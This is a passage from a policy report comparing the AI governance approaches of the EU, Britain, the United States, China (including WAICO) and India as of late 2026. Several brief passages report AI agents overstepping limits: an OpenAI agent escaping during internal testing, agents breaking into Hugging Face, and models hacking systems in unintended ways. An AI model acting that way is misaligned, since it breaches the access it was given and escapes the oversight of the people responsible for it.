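The best argument for the EU's governance model is that companies cannot opt out of it. When OpenAI and Anthropic had their accidents, the Commission could ask questions that the companies were legally required to answer, a power that no summit text gives a government. The Act also protects people against ordinary harms that testing frontier models does not prevent, such as unfair treatment by a bank or an employer.

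Critics object to the cost and slowness of the EU's approach, and the Omnibus suggests that the EU partly agrees. Defenders can reply that the delay affects high-risk uses and leaves the powers over general-purpose models untouched, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The heaviest duties for models also fall on a few very large developers, which can afford them. These points answer the criticism well for frontier AI, but they don't help a small medical software company that still lacks the standards it needs to plan its spending.

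A greater problem is whether the EU will use its powers. The AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under another law, so a penalty for OpenAI or Anthropic could lead to a trade dispute. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for active enforcement, thinks the first three to six months will shape enforcement for years. In the first four months, to December, the Commission issued only requests for information, which is normal for a new regulator and too little to judge it by.

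Britain's approach is faster. The institute can change its tests as soon as models change, whereas the EU needed legislation to move a deadline. Companies may also show more to a tester that cannot fine them, and OpenAI's decision to switch off Astra's filters is consistent with this. The weakness is that the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse access. Access has clearly improved since early 2024, when most of the developers that had promised it had reportedly not yet provided it.

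Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development to fix this. Belfield describes a gradual route in which companies must first share their own test results, then let institutes test their models, and finally get a regulator's permission to release high-risk ones. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Britain could adopt the early steps of Belfield's route without copying the whole AI Act, though legal powers might make companies more guarded with the institute's researchers.

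In an open letter reported by Uuk, campaigners and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the technical capacity to check those claims, including the results of safety tests. Britain's institute already does this work but, unlike the EU, has no power to require companies to allow it.

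## What governance model does the United States promote?

The United States asks other governments to regulate AI lightly, buy American systems and avoid creating international bodies that could write rules. At home it has no general federal AI law and relies mostly on existing laws and companies' promises. It is much stricter about exports. In 2026 it used export controls to decide who could use an American company's newest models and whom foreign data centres could serve.

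### From safety to opportunity

Joe Biden's administration backed all five government texts from Bletchley and Seoul, set up an AI safety institute and chaired the first meeting of the international network. At home, it also relied on voluntary commitments, which it obtained from AI companies on safety in July and September 2023, before the first summit, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). It was stricter on exports. In January 2025, Biden's last month in office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips.

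A month later in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He was troubled by reports that foreign governments might regulate American technology companies more tightly, and said that "America cannot and will not accept that" (CBS News, *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*). He also promised to stop authoritarian governments from using stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance (transcript in Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Vance was promoting few rules for American companies and strict limits on rivals, and the administration has kept to both.

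A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, "totally" rejected global governance of AI. In his speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also accused the UN Global Dialogue of maintaining an "atmosphere of fear" and called climate and equity obsessions that become excuses for bureaucracy. He welcomed the change in the summits' titles from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic.

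Kratsios wanted rules for particular uses and sectors, based on existing law, so that companies would know what to expect. This is close to the British principle of regulating uses through existing regulators. He also supported a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. But he objected to rules made above the national level, because he thought AI governance "must be local".

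The United States could still endorse the New Delhi Declaration because its voluntary terms included nothing Kratsios had rejected. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but this explanation is an inference from American conduct, not an official one.

### Selling the whole system

The administration set out its programme in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. One goal is to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" (quoted in Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*).

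The export programme puts this goal into practice. Under Executive Order 14320, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration promotes packages covering the full "stack", from chips and data centres to models and the services that run on them. NYU DRI's *Building Trusted AI Ecosystems* explains the reasoning: a buyer that runs American software on a hostile country's equipment would still depend on that country.

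Kratsios presented the packages as a route to sovereign AI. No country can make every part of the stack itself, he argued, so a government gains more control by owning a good American data centre than by spending years trying to build its own chips. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies. He announced several kinds of help for buyers:

- a National Champions Initiative to include foreign companies' products in American packages
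- new AI programmes at the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other American agencies, plus a new World Bank fund
- a Tech Prosperity Corps, a new Peace Corps initiative that will send technical volunteers to countries that import American systems
- an initiative on standards for AI agents, led by industry

These measures address real problems, because a health ministry that cannot afford servers or find engineers gets little from another set of principles. But Kratsios gave no budget for any of them, so their value depends on how much the agencies lend and on what terms.

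### What is Pax Silica?

Pax Silica is the administration's main diplomatic group for AI. Its members cooperate on the AI supply chain, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres, and want to depend less on China. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists seven countries that signed the group's founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom signed ten months after refusing to sign the Paris statement.

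Pax Silica has grown quickly. India joined during the New Delhi summit, and the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined at the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026). By then the group had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Its members include the UAE and Qatar. Thirty-five governments signed a separate text at the June summit, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, and some reports mistakenly give that number as the group's membership.

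The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published in full by Japan, is the closest thing to an American alternative to the summit declarations. Its signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, plan joint research on energy and chips, and want to make it easier for companies to invest across borders. They may also export AI systems together. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text. It is as loosely worded as the declarations, with verbs such as "aim", "seek" and "endeavor".

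Members of Pax Silica sign its general declaration and then negotiate individual agreements with Washington. Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, likes this arrangement because the United States can ask each partner for what it does best, such as refining minerals or packaging chips. The arrangement also gives Washington more influence than it would have if members negotiated together. Critics call Pax Silica unfocused and centred on the United States, and question why it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

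Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results by mid-2026: a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot project for ports and customs in Panama, and a planned industrial zone in the Philippines that still needed agreements with companies. A proposed fund would draw on investors from Japan, Singapore and the UAE. He wanted specific investments by the group's first anniversary in December 2026.

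### How chip exports set rules for foreign buyers

The United States influences foreign data centres more through chips than through any of these texts. American export law applies to advanced AI chips even after they leave the country, so the US government can attach conditions to their later use.

For years there was a gap in these controls. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent them from a data centre in another country. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In November 2026 it changed course with an interim rule that took effect on the 19th. The rule works in four steps:

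1. Before a sale, the chip supplier checks what the data centre knows about its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide this information, the rule treats the supplier as knowing of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
2. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to its foreign subsidiary. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.
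3. The duty continues after delivery. If the data centre later takes on such a customer, it must get permission, even for chips it has already installed.
4. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

Suppose a Brazilian data centre company owns 5,000 H100 chips and wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's local subsidiary. It would need American permission, although the chips, the building and both companies' staff are in Brazil. This would be true even if the Brazilian government had not signed any agreement.

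The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the United States sees a higher risk that chips there will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Singapore is on the list despite being a founding signatory of Pax Silica. The rule formally cancels Biden's tiers, which Kratsios had criticised for putting India in a "supposed second tier", but it still treats some partners as less trustworthy than others.

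Unlike summit declarations, these controls are enforceable, but they cover a narrow danger. They limit who can rent the chips and do not require any customer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. They may also face a legal challenge, since WilmerHale notes that the department had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access. The controls work only while buyers prefer American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Those companies are trying to build their own supply, so the American advantage could shrink.

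### Light rules at home, with exceptions

The administration had opposed AI regulation strongly enough to support a moratorium on state AI laws, but its domestic policy changed abruptly in June 2026. Alarmed by the hacking abilities of new models, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. Kerry reports that negotiations cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Soon afterwards, the government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

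Several states have gone further and passed binding laws. California can already fine large developers for violating their own safety frameworks, and in October it added a process for approving AI auditors. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Several leading developers are headquartered in California, so the state's law can matter more to them than federal policy.

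At the White House on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described the accord as "self-policing". The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is why the term appears in recent American documents. All six companies had already joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so the accord is best compared with those commitments.

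| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies by 2025 | Six companies |
| Dangerous capabilities | Each company sets thresholds | Companies monitor them, with no thresholds |
| If risks stay too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Fix any problems identified |
| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator |
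| Responsibility inside the company | Named roles and sufficient resources | An internal team and an independent board committee |

The accord is stronger on outside checks. Most companies had scored zero for internal audit in SaferAI's review, so even a promise of audits is progress. The accord also calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", as happened that summer. But it drops the promise to stop, and it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can therefore choose who checks its work and how.

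The accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn its terms into law over time, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In late October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require similar risk management and outside evaluation. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials and gave it 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, but rivals who agree on how fast or how carefully to work can break competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged plan to slow development.

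### The dialogue with China

On 25 September, four days before the accord, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent described its aims in a speech before Trump's next trip to China. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the two governments would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and would exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. The second aim resembles the Bletchley statement on safety testing, which China did not back.

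Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would be an important limit, but no written statement released after the talks included it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Without a text, nobody can tell whether "major" actions include, for example, an automated cyberattack on a power grid.

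After the meeting, Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Yet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he means the United States will accept limits it negotiates directly with China but not rules from an international body. The other countries at the AI summits would then have little say in the limits on the two leading AI powers.

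### What Washington wants from the G20

The United States will host the G20 leaders at Trump's resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. It has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and made AI one of three main subjects, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Trump expects Xi to attend.

The United States would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, a White House official said before a preparatory meeting in North Carolina on 1 September (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, citing Reuters). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, attended in person. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

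The G20 cannot impose rules, so a statement against new institutions would not close the UN Global Dialogue or bind the EU. It would mainly give governments that dislike international oversight agreed wording to quote at later meetings, including the one in Geneva. Because the G20 works by consensus, Canada or the EU could block that wording, just as the United States could block any support for a new regulator.

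### Adoption, dependence and safety

Kratsios's best argument is that rules written for speculative risks can hurt the countries with the least AI. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while a new competitor in Nairobi may be unable to, so heavy regulation protects the leading companies. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* makes a similar case for "permissionless innovation", in which companies may try new products without first asking a regulator. The argument is much stronger against broad duties on ordinary software than against rules for frontier models, which only a few very large companies can build.

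Allies object mainly to dependence on the United States. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Europeans to look for alternatives to American technology. He thinks cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's models did similar damage to the export programme. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, although many of these began before the order.

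Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, defended a careful release of the most advanced models as a way to protect partners from attack (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)). That is a good reason to delay a model that could help hackers, but it does not reassure a government whose tax office or hospitals depend on American AI and which could lose access to new models within days. Kratsios's promise that the system is "yours" is true of the building, the servers and any open models the buyer has already downloaded, but the US government can still decide who has access to models that run on an American company's computers.

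The safety objection is that American developers remain the main judges of their own work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems vastly more capable than themselves, and called on AI researchers to depart from the "default path". Meta had signed the accord two months earlier. Kerry wants Congress to require risk assessments, monitoring and more openness, and thinks fears that this would slow AI down are overblown because many businesses already do these things.

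Bessent replies that current AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A lead would help against attacks from abroad, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI, and being ahead of China did not prevent that attack.

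## What governance model does China promote?

China regulates AI services strictly at home but promotes a much looser approach abroad. Its domestic rules cover recommendation systems, deepfakes and chatbots in detail, partly to control what Chinese users see. It offers other governments training and cheap AI models that anyone can download, and supports the principle that each state decides how to govern AI on its own territory. In July 2026 it founded WAICO, a permanent organisation in Shanghai, to promote this approach.

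### Binding rules for services at home

The Chinese government has regulated AI one type of service at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces most of the rules.

| Rules | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Influential services register their algorithms and let users switch off personal recommendations |
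| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Services label deepfakes that could mislead people and check users' identities |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Influential services pass a security assessment and register before they open to the public |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | AI-made content carries a label people can see and another hidden in the file |

"Influential" here means able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most popular chatbots.

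A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must follow the 2023 measures, which forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state and require respect for "core socialist values". They also cover discrimination, privacy and copyright. A 2024 technical standard calls for the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. The company then registers the chatbot and, in practice, waits for the regulator's approval.

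The Chinese regulator can therefore hold up a release, which Britain's AI Security Institute cannot do. But its tests mainly concern what a chatbot tells people. The 2023 measures exempt models used only for research or within a company. They would not cover an AI agent that escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, although China's hacking laws might.

The measures also exempt services that are not offered to the public in China. A Chinese company can sell a chatbot to a hospital in Kenya without registering it, and the Chinese government does not ask Kenya to adopt similar rules.

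### What China offers abroad

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Under its short list of principles, companies that supply AI abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty and laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion in another country or interfere in its affairs. All states should have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. China also opposed "exclusive groups" and restrictions on technology, an obvious reference to American export controls.

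The initiative does address safety, calling for risk-based testing and for AI to remain under human control. It also supports discussions at the United Nations about a new international institution for AI. The following July, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building without a vote.

China published a longer programme, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, on 26 July 2025, three days after the United States released its own AI action plan. In Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the introduction suggests that AI can be an "international public good", one that should benefit every country. The plan's 13 points cover practical subjects such as data centres, shared data, energy use, technical standards and AI in public services. On safety, it supports testing, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies.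 It also backs the UN's scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue. Like most summit declarations, it sets no budget or deadlines.

Both texts start from sovereignty, as does a leaders' text from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. Under the extract in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, members coordinate their rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". They may also finance each other's AI projects, but only voluntarily.

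China can offer other governments AI models as well as governance texts, because Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights. A government that downloads such a model can run it on its own servers and adapt it to local languages, and no foreign government can switch it off. That promise became easier to believe after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. At the UN Global Dialogue a few weeks later, China presented its low-cost open models as a way to reduce inequality in AI, while the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

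An open model does not make its user fully independent. Someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity, and a country with few engineers will need outside help to maintain the system. The model may also keep restrictions on political content that its developer built in for the Chinese market, unless the user retrains it.

### From a conference speech to a treaty

China uses the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to announce its larger proposals. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation there on the day the action plan appeared. That November, Xi promoted the idea in South Korea at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. By June 2026 the government was inviting other countries to join and preparing to set up the organisation,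 according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference. Xi opened the conference in person for the first time. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 432 speakers from abroad. Few large American technology companies took part.

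Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets this warning as a clear rebuke of American policy.

Xinhua's headline is defensible if "organisation" means a separate body with its own treaty. Governments had already cooperated on AI, for example in the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, but that group relies on the OECD for its staff.

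### What does WAICO's agreement establish?

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN agency. Its general aim is to promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Russian reports on the agreement are more specific. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* lists wider access to AI technology and services among the aims, along with safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* adds that WAICO will help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine.

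The Chinese ministry and the Russian reports describe WAICO's purposes, but they do not explain which organs it will have, how members will vote, who will fund it or how its head will be chosen. They also do not mention any power to inspect members, penalise them or write binding rules. Such powers would be hard to reconcile with China's emphasis on sovereignty, so WAICO will probably depend on voluntary cooperation.

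The signatories still have to ratify or accept the agreement. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first country to do so, and Russia followed later that month. China is also the depositary, so it keeps the original agreement and records which countries have accepted it. This administrative role brings no extra votes.

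The agreement's effective date is less clear. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government decree that accepted the agreement, so the date may apply only to the decree. None of these reports gives the number of ratifications WAICO needs.

On 9 November, China's foreign ministry still described WAICO as in preparation. It wanted the organisation to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

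WAICO members have already met in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, so the organisation's internal structure may still be open to negotiation. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that some members welcomed the proposal. Iranian officials also called for affordable access to computing power and models, and criticised sanctions and the military use of AI.

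### The founding members

The first 29 signatories, by region, were:

- **Asia (12):** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- **Africa (10):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
- **Latin America and the Caribbean (4):** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
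- **Europe (3):** Belarus, Russia and Serbia

The names come from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The website is best known for cars, but its list matches the totals for Asia and Africa in The Next Web's report and includes every country that the Chinese ministry named.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). This brings the total to 37, but the Chinese foreign ministry counts 38 founding members and does not name them all.

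Oman is the only Gulf state among the 37. The Business Times notes that no G7 or EU member was among the first 29, and none was among the next eight.

### China at other governments' summits

China has taken part in the AI summits without committing to the series. It endorsed the broad declarations that Britain, France and India opened to many countries, but none of the government texts from Seoul, where it was invited only to the ministers' meeting. It sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris, a more senior official than it had sent to Bletchley.

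China is not in the network of AI safety institutes, but around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese research bodies set up the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in similar discussions.

### What did APEC agree on AI in November 2026?

China hosted the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. This was a harder test of its diplomacy than WAICO because APEC works by consensus and its members include the United States and several US allies.

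China proposed a statement on the digital economy and AI before the APEC leaders met. China wanted members to use AI more widely for people's well-being while addressing unsafe development and digital divides, according to El Balad's *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* (2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, told reporters on 17 November that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI (CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*).

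The AI governance passage in the Shenzhen Outlook, the leaders' 23-point text, only commends APEC's efforts to advance discussion, such as its existing AI initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). The Paraguayan newspaper had expected China to push for AI regulation and calls the subject an important point of contention with the United States. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" at the same meeting would explain the weak wording.

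City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), a Chinese account, describes the text more favorably, as a four-year roadmap that includes AI governance. However, the four-year plan it names, for 2027 to 2030, is about digital trade, and the article notes that APEC's commitments are voluntary.

The leaders also adopted a separate statement on technology and jobs. Its title, as published in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), refers to "emerging technologies", while China's proposal had named AI. If this was the statement China had proposed, China probably had to narrow it to get agreement. The new American limits on renting AI chips to Chinese companies took effect the day the leaders adopted the statement.

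At least six of APEC's 21 members had signed the WAICO agreement: Brunei, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam. China can make more progress in WAICO, which it founded, than in APEC, where the United States has to agree to decisions.

### The case for China's approach

Supporters say China is giving a voice to countries the early summits left out. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, thought WAICO could become a leading international institution.

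The guest lists support the complaint about exclusion. Of the 37 named signatories of WAICO, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya attended the 2023 Bletchley summit. A government that wasn't invited to discuss AI in 2023 has little reason to refuse a founding seat in 2026, especially if it comes with training and technology. WAICO should also have a permanent headquarters, which the AI summit series lacks.

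### Who would control WAICO?

China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members, so critics have good reason to worry about Chinese control. Supporters can answer that every organisation needs a host and that the agreement makes WAICO independent. The United States, for example, hosts the UN headquarters but has only one vote in the General Assembly. That comparison works only if WAICO's members also have equal votes and China does not pay for most of the work. Without details on voting and funding, the agreement shows little more than that WAICO is legally independent.

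The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. For example, Chinese engineers might train officials from a transport ministry on Chinese models. The ministry would then buy software that works with those models and base its technical standards on them, so changing supplier five years later would be expensive. The American export programme for complete AI systems could create the same dependence. Members can reduce this risk by having several partners, as Kenya does by belonging to both WAICO and the international network of AI safety institutes.

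A more serious objection is that capacity-building could help a government watch its opponents. Chinese companies already sell cameras and face-recognition systems to police forces abroad. China's emphasis on sovereignty also makes it harder for other members to object to how a government treats its own citizens. The Chinese ministry's summary of the agreement calls it "people-centered" but does not mention human rights, which the Council of Europe's AI treaty requires its parties to protect.

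Western companies sell surveillance technology too, and Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which also affirms national sovereignty and omits human rights. China's defenders can fairly accuse Western governments of inconsistency, but that doesn't protect journalists whom the police track with imported systems.

WAICO also appears to require little of its members. The official descriptions include no requirement for developers to test models or for governments to report accidents. Supporters can argue that a country short of engineers needs training more than it needs more duties, and that training does not require binding rules. This argument is reasonable for most of the founders but less convincing for China, whose companies build some of the most capable models in the organisation. None of the three Chinese signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments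 had published a safety framework by December 2025.

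## What do India and other Asian middle powers promote?

India offers developing countries a way to use AI without first passing an AI law or buying everything from American or Chinese companies. Its governance model combines existing laws, safeguards built into software, subsidised chips, and the shared public identity and payment systems it developed over the past decade. South Korea, Japan and Singapore are also middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight other than the United States and China. Each has chosen a different mix of law and voluntary measures.

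### Existing law first

In November 2025, India's IT ministry released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee it had appointed. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law yet. As in Britain, existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, with the Reserve Bank of India covering banks. The criminal code already covers impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection law covers training models on personal data without consent.

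The committee also looked for gaps in existing law. India bans medical tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, because some parents would abort a girl. An AI model that reads scans could be misused to reveal the sex, so the committee wanted that law reviewed. It also asked for clearer rules on liability. Indian law protects search engines and similar services from liability for other people's content, but this probably does not cover a chatbot that writes the content itself.

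One of the seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and most of the new measures are voluntary at first, though regulators could later make some compulsory. Companies would report accidents to a national database without risking a penalty. The committee also listed loss of control over AI among the main risks. It recommended human oversight of critical decisions and automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for a person to follow, such as trading software.

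In April 2026 the government set up the coordinating body that the committee had proposed. The body will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy* (2026). The EU sorts uses mainly by the harm they could do, whereas the Indian body will also consider whether the country has the data, skills and laws for them, and whether workers could adjust. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reports that the body also wants to fund selected uses that show results within 12 to 18 months, with priority for health care, agriculture and education.

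### How would India offer a public system to another country?

India's best-known digital successes are Aadhaar, an identity system, and UPI, which moves money instantly between bank accounts. Officials call such systems digital public infrastructure because companies and ministries can build services on them. The committee argued that these shared systems could make AI affordable in countries that cannot pay for separate systems in every sector.

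Suppose Namibia wants its banks to lend to small farmers who have no credit history. An offer based on the Indian approach could work like this:

1. **Identity.** Namibia installs MOSIP, open-source identity software developed in Bengaluru, so that a bank can confirm who is applying. The Namibian government runs the software and keeps the data.
2. **Payments.** Farmers receive money for their crops through an instant payment system, which leaves a record of their income. Namibia's central bank agreed in 2024 to build one with the international arm of India's payments corporation.
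3. **Consent.** A farmer approves a consent token, a digital permission to send her payment records to one bank for one loan application. Without the token, the system does not release the records.
4. **AI.** The bank's model estimates whether she can repay, and a voice assistant explains the decision in her own language.

Indian officials call the third step a "techno-legal" safeguard because the software itself enforces a legal rule. India already uses consent tokens in finance, and the committee discussed extending them to AI training data. It conceded that privacy technology can make a model perform worse on some tests and does little to control the model after training. In the Namibian example, the token would protect the farmer's records but would not stop the model from rejecting her unfairly because of where she lives.

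The identity and payment systems have spread furthest. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have used MOSIP for national identity systems, and shops in several countries, including the UAE, accept UPI payments. The AI part is mostly a proposal. Namibia, for example, would have to collect speech data for its own languages, because India built Bhashini, its public translation service, for Indian languages.

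### What India told its summit guests

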